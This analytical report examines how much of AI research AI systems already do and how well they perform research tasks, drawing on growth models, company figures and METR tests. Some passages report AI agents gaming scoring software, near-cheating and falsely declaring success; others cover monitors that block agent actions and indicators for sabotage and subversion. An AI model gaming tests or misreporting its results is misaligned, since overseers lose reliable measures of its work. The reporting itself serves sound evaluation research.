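In the expression, a more capable model counts only as a larger AI workforce. This leaves out the gain from tasks the previous model couldn't do, which is most of the gain in the worked example. A small share of spending is therefore weak evidence that the next model won't matter much.

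There are several other reasons to be careful with spending shares:

- The company may be wrong about what its inputs are worth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending still shows what the company believes, which is informative, but a belief is not a measurement.
- Spending may not have settled. When the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, it would have been a remarkable coincidence if the company had chosen the best mix throughout.
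- Money can't always buy more of an input. If a company wants more top researchers than it can find at the salaries it pays, the human share of spending understates how much people contribute.
- The right price for a chip is unclear. A company that counts only what it paid for its chips ignores the revenue it would have earned by using them for customers.

Even an accurate elasticity holds only for small changes. If an elasticity of 9% stayed constant, making the AI workforce ten times larger would add 23% to research. In the worked example it adds 9%, because the elasticity falls as the workforce grows.

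AI's share of spending is rarely a reliable measure of its share of tasks. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models whole sectors of the economy. In its model, labour's share of costs equals its share of tasks when $\sigma$ is one, but at any other value it also depends on wages and the cost of capital.

For example, suppose AI labour in the first row becomes another hundred times cheaper while AI can still do half the tasks. The company would then want a pool ten times as large, but AI's share of spending would drop from 9% to 1%, which might be mistaken for a sign that the company was using less AI. If AI learned to do 90% of the tasks at the original price, its share would instead rise from 9% to 47%.

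*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies report compute as a percentage of all AI R&D spending. A rising percentage could be a sign of automation. But the measure includes compute for experiments and training, so it can rise just because a company runs bigger experiments. It can also fall when AI labour gets cheaper. It would be more useful for companies to report inference compute for research separately, along with its price and an estimate of the tasks AI can do.

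### Better AI or broader AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2017 model, develops a version for research in any field. He asks how much faster a field would advance if machines got better at their current tasks, took over more tasks, or both. The answer depends on the share of tasks machines do, their productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. "Machines" here includes AI, microscopes, particle accelerators and anything else that isn't labour.

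Tadepalli holds the number of researchers fixed, while Jones holds the budget fixed and lets the research team choose how to spend it. If machines get cheaper, Jones's team can use the savings to hire people. The basic logic is much the same under both assumptions, but the limits on how far research can speed up differ.

Jones finds that machines' share of spending can never exceed their share of tasks. The two are equal only when machines cost as much per unit of work as people do. In that case, automating the remaining tasks with equally expensive machines wouldn't speed up research. If machines do many tasks but account for only a small share of spending, that is a good sign, because it means they are far cheaper than people.

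The following results assume that machines start with half the tasks and a third of the spending, and that bottlenecks are as strong as in the worked example above. (Jones measures them with a parameter $\theta$, and his value of −1 is the same as a $\sigma$ of 0.5.)

| Change in machines | Research becomes faster by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at half of their current tasks | 1.44 |
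| Infinitely productive at all of their current tasks | 2.25 |
| Take over all human tasks, at their current productivity | 2.25 |
| Infinitely productive, and take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 |
| Infinitely productive, and take over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

The figure of 2.25 for infinitely productive machines is the product of two factors of 1.5. The team no longer has to pay for machine work, so it can spend its whole budget on people instead of two-thirds of it, and human tasks go 1.5 times as fast. Machine tasks also no longer take any time, which gives the second factor of 1.5. No improvement in the machines can speed up the remaining human tasks any further.

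Jones also calculates that making research ten times as fast would require machines to take over at least about half of the tasks people now do, however productive the machines were. If they took over 60%, they would also need to be about 100 times as productive as today. At 80%, they would need to be about 10 times as productive, so once machines can do more than half of the tasks, extending them to more tasks greatly reduces how productive they need to be. Jones concludes that even millions of AI geniuses in a data centre wouldn't transform a field if they could do only a minority of its research tasks.

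The starting numbers fit AI companies poorly. Machines' one-third share of spending comes from US and OECD figures for research in general, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of training AI models. If machines started with two-thirds of the spending, infinite productivity at their current tasks would make research nine times as fast. But much of that money pays for experiments and training runs, which a smarter AI researcher doesn't make free. An AI company is therefore closer to the case where only some machine tasks improve.

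The strength of bottlenecks is the hardest number to estimate. Jones's best evidence is a 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which compared the outcomes of research teams in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found bottlenecks in every field, with a median $\theta$ of about −1. But the study looked at differences between people, and a team with one weak member may not behave like a team with a very fast machine.

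Jones also points out that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that speeding up one narrow task isn't enough to speed up a whole field to the same degree, but it is less relevant to AI that can do a large share of the tasks. Jones expects much larger gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

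Tadepalli's value of 0.61 comes from a model of automation in the whole economy, so neither number is a measurement of AI research. Jones suggests getting one through an experiment that varies how much work goes into particular tasks of a research project and measures how much the whole project improves.

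## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

The value of a larger AI workforce depends heavily on the share of research tasks that AI can do, and no company reports that share directly. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published figures in 2026 on how much of their own work AI does. The figures vary from about 12% to more than 90%, mostly because the companies counted different things.

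### Code

Code is the easiest part of the work to count. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

The 80% figure includes only lines that Anthropic's software can trace to Claude. People didn't write all of the remaining 20%, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and some of the other code was generated automatically by other programs. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure leaves out.

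The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The daily number had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 once Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the code merged in that quarter, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers with agents are unlikely to type 60% more code than they did without them, so either Claude's true share is well above 80% or automatically generated code accounts for much of the rest.

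Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and the median estimate in a survey of its research staff was a fourfold gain. In October 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

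Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes raised Claude's share of the code without reducing people's existing work.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The figure covers all of Google, not just the teams that build AI models, and engineers still have to approve the code. The article compares it with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code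 they contributed in 2025. That share is lower than Google's even though it includes code that AI only assisted. AI companies are therefore probably ahead of the wider industry, although the survey's earlier date may explain part of the gap.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety and security report on the model of that name, states that AI writes over 75% of the code, but autonomous agents submit only 11.9% of pull requests (bundles of changes proposed for merging), up from 7.5% in April. The pull request figure is better evidence of whether an engineer or an agent was in charge, which the share of lines can't show. If an engineer gets most of the lines from an assistant, checks them and submits them, the lines count as AI's but the pull request counts as the engineer's.

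AI can write most of a team's code while submitting few of its pull requests. Suppose a team submits ten pull requests of equal size. Engineers submit nine, in which AI wrote 75% of the lines, and an agent writes and submits the tenth alone. AI has then written 77.5% of the code but submitted 10% of the pull requests. Pull requests are an imperfect unit too, since one may fix a typo and another may rewrite the training software. An agent that submits many small fixes can raise its share of pull requests without doing any difficult work.

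Google DeepMind's report concludes that AI R&D has not sped up significantly from end to end, and that people remain involved even though AI is taking over some components. On 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which makes his statement easier to reconcile with the report.

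### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to cover the rest of the work as well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to track how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the company's compute goes. The first of these is the R&D Automation Index. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic produced it:

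1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026.
2. It arranged them in a tree of 542 kinds of work, of which the 378 most specific served as categories.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each category of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude evaluator gave each category an automation level.

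The index then weights the categories by staff time, so a task that occupies fifty people counts for more than one that occupies two.

The levels come from Epoch AI and resemble the grades for self-driving cars. They run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). In the levels between, AI first assists, then collaborates, then leads. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

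In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February 2026. More than 90% of the work in August was at the "AI collaborates" level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

The task-based growth models require a single number for the share of tasks AI can do, but the index gives different shares depending on what counts. If only fully autonomous work counts, the share is zero. If work led by Claude also counts, it is 26%, and with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even an unlimited AI workforce could raise research output only 1.8-fold. If collaboration counts too, the share is 90% and the limit, at the same elasticity, is a hundredfold. The 90% figure is surely too generous, because a person who has to work alongside the AI can still slow it down. The models have no category for shared work, which makes up around two-thirds of Anthropic's AI R&D.

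### Claude as its own judge

Claude both described each kind of work and gave the rating. A separate evaluator stops one copy from grading its own answer, but copies of Claude may well share a mistaken idea of what it means to lead a task.

The ratings also depend on what Claude can see. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) points out that agents leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than human work. A researcher who solves a problem on a walk, or talks a colleague out of a bad experiment over lunch, leaves no such record, so a rater that relies on documents will tend to miss human work and overstate AI's part.

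A modest bias could noticeably change the headline figure because so much of the work is one level below "leads". If Claude wrongly rated a tenth of the "collaborates" work as "leads", a true share of 19% would be measured as 26%.

A constant bias of this kind can't explain the growth since February, though. If Claude had been equally lenient then, it would have put more than 1% of February's work at "leads", unless people and AI were collaborating on very little at the time. But if a newer model did the later ratings and used a looser standard for "leads", part of the increase could come from the change of rater.

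Anthropic has tested a Claude judge for bias in a related experiment. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

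Anthropic checked the judge by repeating the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong. The models won only about 20% of the time, so the judge doesn't simply prefer Claude's answers. But neither set of moments is a fair sample of research decisions, so the results can't show how often Claude would choose better than a researcher overall.

The automation index needs its own check. For example, Anthropic's staff could rate a random sample of the 378 categories without seeing Claude's answers, and the company could publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed. Outsiders may also be able to test the figures, since Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. But the evaluators may not be able to publish everything they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic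 in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

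The intern claim is about what a system can do, whereas code shares and Anthropic's index measure how much AI does in practice. OpenAI's evidence suggests that the intern still needs a fair amount of help. Agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That may be acceptable in an intern, but it is a bigger problem for a large AI labour pool, because a company can't give a task to a thousand copies at once if most of them will need a person's attention.

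The success rates may also be somewhat too high. An AI classifier judged the sessions, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. If uncertain outcomes are more common in open-ended research than in routine coding, the remaining sessions are easier than the work as a whole.

OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the human total. The August figure means that agents accounted for about three-quarters of the combined hours (3.1 out of 4.1 days), but not necessarily three-quarters of the work, because hours an agent spends pursuing a wrong idea count as much as hours spent finding an important bug.

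AI use varied widely among OpenAI's researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those in the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so some of the gap may reflect different jobs.

Most of these figures show AI doing more, but people could still be doing as much as before. OpenAI has one small piece of evidence that people are doing less. Its researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. OpenAI's data also show agents providing much more technical help than in January.

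### Why the shares differ

AI's shares of the code, tasks and decisions in a project can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. The project took 100 hours of staff time before the team had agents and now takes 45.

| Work | Staff hours before | Staff hours now | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 | 5 | Leads |
| Running experiments | 20 | 5 | Leads |
| Analysing results | 20 | 15 | Assists |
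| Choosing what to try | 20 | 20 | None |

AI writes all of the code but makes none of the decisions about what to try. It leads 60% of the work if each task is weighted by the hours it used to take, but only 22% if each is weighted by the hours people spend on it now.

The choice of weights matters for Anthropic's index because its sample of tasks dates from July 2026, when Claude already wrote most of the code. If tasks are weighted by current staff hours, a task counts for less as Claude takes over more of it, so the index could rise slowly even while automation advanced quickly. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own data, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up a larger share of researchers' effort. Weighting by earlier staff hours would avoid this problem but give no weight to new tasks, such as reviewing what agents have done.

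Decisions are even harder to count than tasks. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, according to IT之家. One monitoring system, which checks actions before agents carry them out, blocked about one in 47,000. Another flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. By simple count, AI makes nearly all the decisions at Anthropic.

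Most of those billion decisions are presumably very small, such as which file to open next. Anthropic describes how employees get more open-ended assignments as they gain experience. A newcomer might fix a broken export button, someone more experienced might find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work. Deciding what to build may take only a few meetings, but it commits the whole team for months, so a measure based on hours or the number of decisions would give it almost no weight.

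OpenAI's token counts, which show agents doing very little high-level planning, have a similar flaw. A plan is short compared with the code that carries it out, so agents might spend 99% of their tokens on other things even if they chose every experiment. The low figure is therefore only weak evidence that people make the plans. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence.

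In its June essay, Anthropic considers what would happen if Claude never learned to choose good research directions. People could spend most of their time setting directions, which Anthropic treats as a single-digit percentage of the work, and leave the rest to Claude. By its own index, the company was still far from this in August, since people led or shared about three-quarters of the work.

### What companies could report

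Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators for tracking AI R&D automation and its effects. They recommend using several together, because none tracks automation perfectly.

| Indicator | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI R&D tests | AI's scores on tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas to test |
| Comparisons with people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks |
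| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a company's safeguards catch |
| Misalignment tests | How prone and how able models are to deceive, sabotage or cheat |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own accounts of how they use AI and what they gain from it |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choosing research agendas, training runs and releases |
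| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, from automatic time tracking |
| Defects | Share of AI's output with defects, by how closely people oversaw it |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to undermine research |
| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread of their performance |
| Use of compute | How a company divides its compute between R&D activities |
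| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of AI R&D spending |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval |

Headcount, compute use and the capital share are fairly easy to report, but they are indirect measures of automation. For example, Chan and colleagues treat a falling headcount as a sign of automation, yet a fast-growing company could automate much of its research and still hire.

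Time tracking would take more work and raise privacy concerns, but it would fill a gap in the published figures. It would supply reliable weights for an index like Anthropic's and show how much of the time people save on coding goes into reviewing code.

The survey of high-stakes decisions would address how much AI influences them, the main question left open by figures on AI's share of code and tasks. Companies would have to define which decisions count, then ask the people involved in each one what part AI played. Lists of what AI agents may do without approval would be a useful complement. They would be hard to exaggerate, because whether an agent may start a large training run on its own, for example, is a yes-or-no fact. But they would miss cases where a person formally approves whatever the AI recommends.

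Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on subversion incidents, compute use, the capital share and AI's part in high-stakes decisions, possibly as industry-wide totals.

None of the indicators has an agreed danger level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that companies publish automation figures without saying what value would make them limit AI's role. It adds that defect rates are a lagging indicator. A company could hand over most of its research to AI and record few defects for some time because nobody had found them yet.

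## How well do AI systems perform AI research tasks in tests?

Tests can show how far an AI system would get alone, which Anthropic's index and OpenAI's logs can't, because they describe people and AI working together. The tester gives a model a task and a computer to work on, then compares the result with what people achieved on the same task. Performance varies greatly with the kind of task. In 2026, AI systems far outdid experts at making a given piece of code run faster, but METR's staff had no use for any of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them.

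### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR computes it:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Some tasks have no reliable timings, so METR uses estimates for those.
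2. A model attempts each task six times as an agent. Software scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic, which means it can take the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

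where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about four hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies of GPT-5 would therefore have helped mainly with the tasks where its results were mixed.

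In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend in the best models' time horizon. By the new estimate, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (3.6-fold growth a year) and has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (6.9-fold growth a year).

Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the tasks used to measure it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

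But progress has stayed fast beyond this easy stretch. By Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length doubled about four and a half times in the first year, which included the easy stretch. It doubled three more times in the second year, or once every four months, when all of the growth was beyond that stretch.

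The human timings are another source of error, since METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after ten, the task counts as three hours long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the growth rate doesn't change. A bias that gets worse with task length would change it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

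### When models outgrow the test

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were too hard for models, since only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that human completion times are more often guessed rather than measured for the longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but decided by March that this was much too conservative.

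METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. Its figure for Claude Mythos Preview is "at least" 16 hours.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found a time horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The lower figure is the better guide to what the model can do without cheating, because the higher one mostly shows that it could fool the scoring software. But the lower figure may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it properly.

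METR published a new set of measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The new tasks raise the limit of what the test can measure, but METR has to estimate the lengths of the longest ones because few people will spend weeks on a task so that it can be timed.

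### Research engineering

METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, was one of the first tests to compare agents with experts on AI research engineering. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making code run faster or getting a better result from a training run. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

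The agents of 2024 are long out of date, and METR now uses the problems in its time-horizon tests. But newer experiments show the same pattern, in which agents start fast and people overtake them later.

Google DeepMind has a more recent internal test of 74 tasks. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, the company says the model completed about half of its runs, compared with 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. As with GPT-5 and the two-hour tasks, this average could mean that the model reliably completes half the tasks or that it can complete any of them, but only some of the time. In the first case, it could take over those tasks completely. In the second, someone would need to check every result.

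AI systems do best when the task is to improve a measured result. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-times result as the speed-up to expect in real training, because the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, but the model's lead over people is still notable because they started from the same code.

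AI systems have also become good at reproducing published research. On CORE-Bench, a model receives a paper's code and data and must use them to get the same results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later.

AI systems are weaker at debugging. The system cards that companies publish with new models describe models that beat experts on optimisation problems but fail debugging tasks that the company's own researchers have solved. One likely reason is that debugging gives less feedback. An agent speeding up code gets a new score after every change, so it can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work. An agent looking for the cause of a bad training run may get no sign that it is close until it finds the answer.

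An incident at Anthropic fits this explanation. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, with little guidance. Claude took about two hours to trace the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, a task that would normally have taken a person two to three days. It tested one setting at a time, and each test gave a clear result because the job either crashed or didn't.

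### Research judgement

METR's November update includes two tests of judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is especially relevant to AI research, because designing evaluations is a normal part of the job. But evaluation design is only one kind of research design, and METR's staff are unusually demanding judges of it.

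Anthropic's comparison of next steps in real research sessions produced more favourable results. In cases where the researcher had gone wrong, Claude Mythos Preview's next step beat the researcher's 64% of the time. Where the researcher's step was strong, the models won about 20% of the time.

These two numbers give a rough idea of what would happen if Claude made every such decision. Suppose a share $q$ of researchers' decisions resemble the bad moments, and the rest resemble the strong ones. Claude would then have the better idea in a share of cases equal to

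$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

This reaches 50% only if $q$ is at least 68%. Replacing all of researchers' choices with Claude's would therefore make research worse on this measure, unless researchers go wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. A researcher who asked Claude for a second opinion could still benefit if they could tell which idea was better. The test doesn't measure whether researchers can do this, since its judge had seen how the session ended.

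The decisions are also small, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing. Judgements about whether the run was worth doing take much longer to score.

### Whole research projects

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with each other.

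The scale ran from the weak supervisor's own performance up to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these two levels in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. That is about 89 hours per agent, or less than four days if they all ran without a break.

This is some of the best evidence that AI systems can run a research project, since the agents designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether they were making progress. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that spend hundreds of hours trying to improve the same score may find methods that suit the test conditions but work less well elsewhere.

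In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to automate the whole research process, including the choice of idea. They set up six agents, each responsible for one stage, and had them attempt four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating experiments. The fourth produced a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI system as first author.

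The failed attempts shared several problems. When the planned method proved difficult, the agents drifted towards a simpler one. They lost track of earlier decisions in long projects and declared success when the results obviously showed failure. Their experiments also showed poor scientific taste. The models are now old, and four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, most of these problems would be easy to miss in a test with a fixed score, because an agent can score highly even after drifting from its plan, and if it declares success too early, it gets a low score and tries again.

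### The expenditure horizon

A time horizon leaves out an agent's cost and treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. In July, METR (2026) proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, for research problems where progress can be measured as a number. It is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and people would make more on a larger one.

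METR tested AI systems on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

METR first estimated how much it costs for people to make progress. Two leading contributors said how long they had spent on six of their records, and a model used code and discussions to estimate the effort behind all the others. Together, these estimates suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

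METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of its chips. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress. The gains they reported were random noise and disappeared when METR repeated the runs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final improvement of about 1.5%. People would be expected to achieve about 4% with the same $10,000.

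The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, but the rejected ones included some of the larger gains. Without them, Opus 4.8 would have kept only about 60% of its speed-up. The remaining 0.9% speed-up is equivalent to around 14 hours of human work. The maintainer particularly liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a better way of loading the training data, but described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". Those changes were less likely to help with other models. Some changes were close to cheating, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target.

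The dollar figures depend heavily on what human progress costs, which METR regards as very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, partly because its figures leave out most of the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas. One contributor estimated this time at about 500 hours over a year. The true horizons may therefore be longer than $3,300. But even $14,400 is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the contest.

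The agents also worked very differently from people. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, whereas each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR attributes part of the agents' spending to its own software, which gave them 32 chips at all times. Cheaper experiments would make the agents look more efficient, but METR doesn't expect them to raise the agents' best possible speed-up by much.

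### The apple-picking model

Even if $3,300 spent on an agent buys as much progress as $3,300 spent on people, running the agent ten times may not produce ten times the progress. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but they pick slowly. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, and once those are bare, more robots of the same height won't help.

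Let $\lambda$ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. If $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds the remaining apples, then

$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high apples, which agents can't reach, so $x_A$ doesn't appear in it.

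Suppose an agent can reach 30% of the possible improvements and finds them ten times as fast as people for the same money ($\lambda = 0.3$, with $r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$ per $1,000).

| Budget | Found by the agent alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $3,400, but a company should switch from the agent to people after spending $1,350. By then the agent has found 22% of the improvements, and the next dollar would buy more improvement if spent on people. The company has still saved money, because people would have needed about $2,500 to find as many.

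This differs from models in which more copies can always make up for a weaker AI. Here, more AI labour uses up the easier improvements sooner, then stalls until a more capable AI model arrives. Progress therefore jumps with each new AI model, then returns to the human rate. In practice the jumps would probably blur together, because companies release AI models often and also use them to help people.

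The evidence from early 2026 fits the model fairly well. By then, AI systems had set or helped set four records in the NanoGPT training contest. One came from replacing slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another from merging two chip operations, for about 0.9%. By comparison, Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, cut training time by 21%. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it.

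Improvements that are easy to find can still be worth a lot. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that added up to an 11% improvement, none of which Karpathy had found by hand. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that evolves programs by trial and selection, found a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity, which amounts to a large number of chips.

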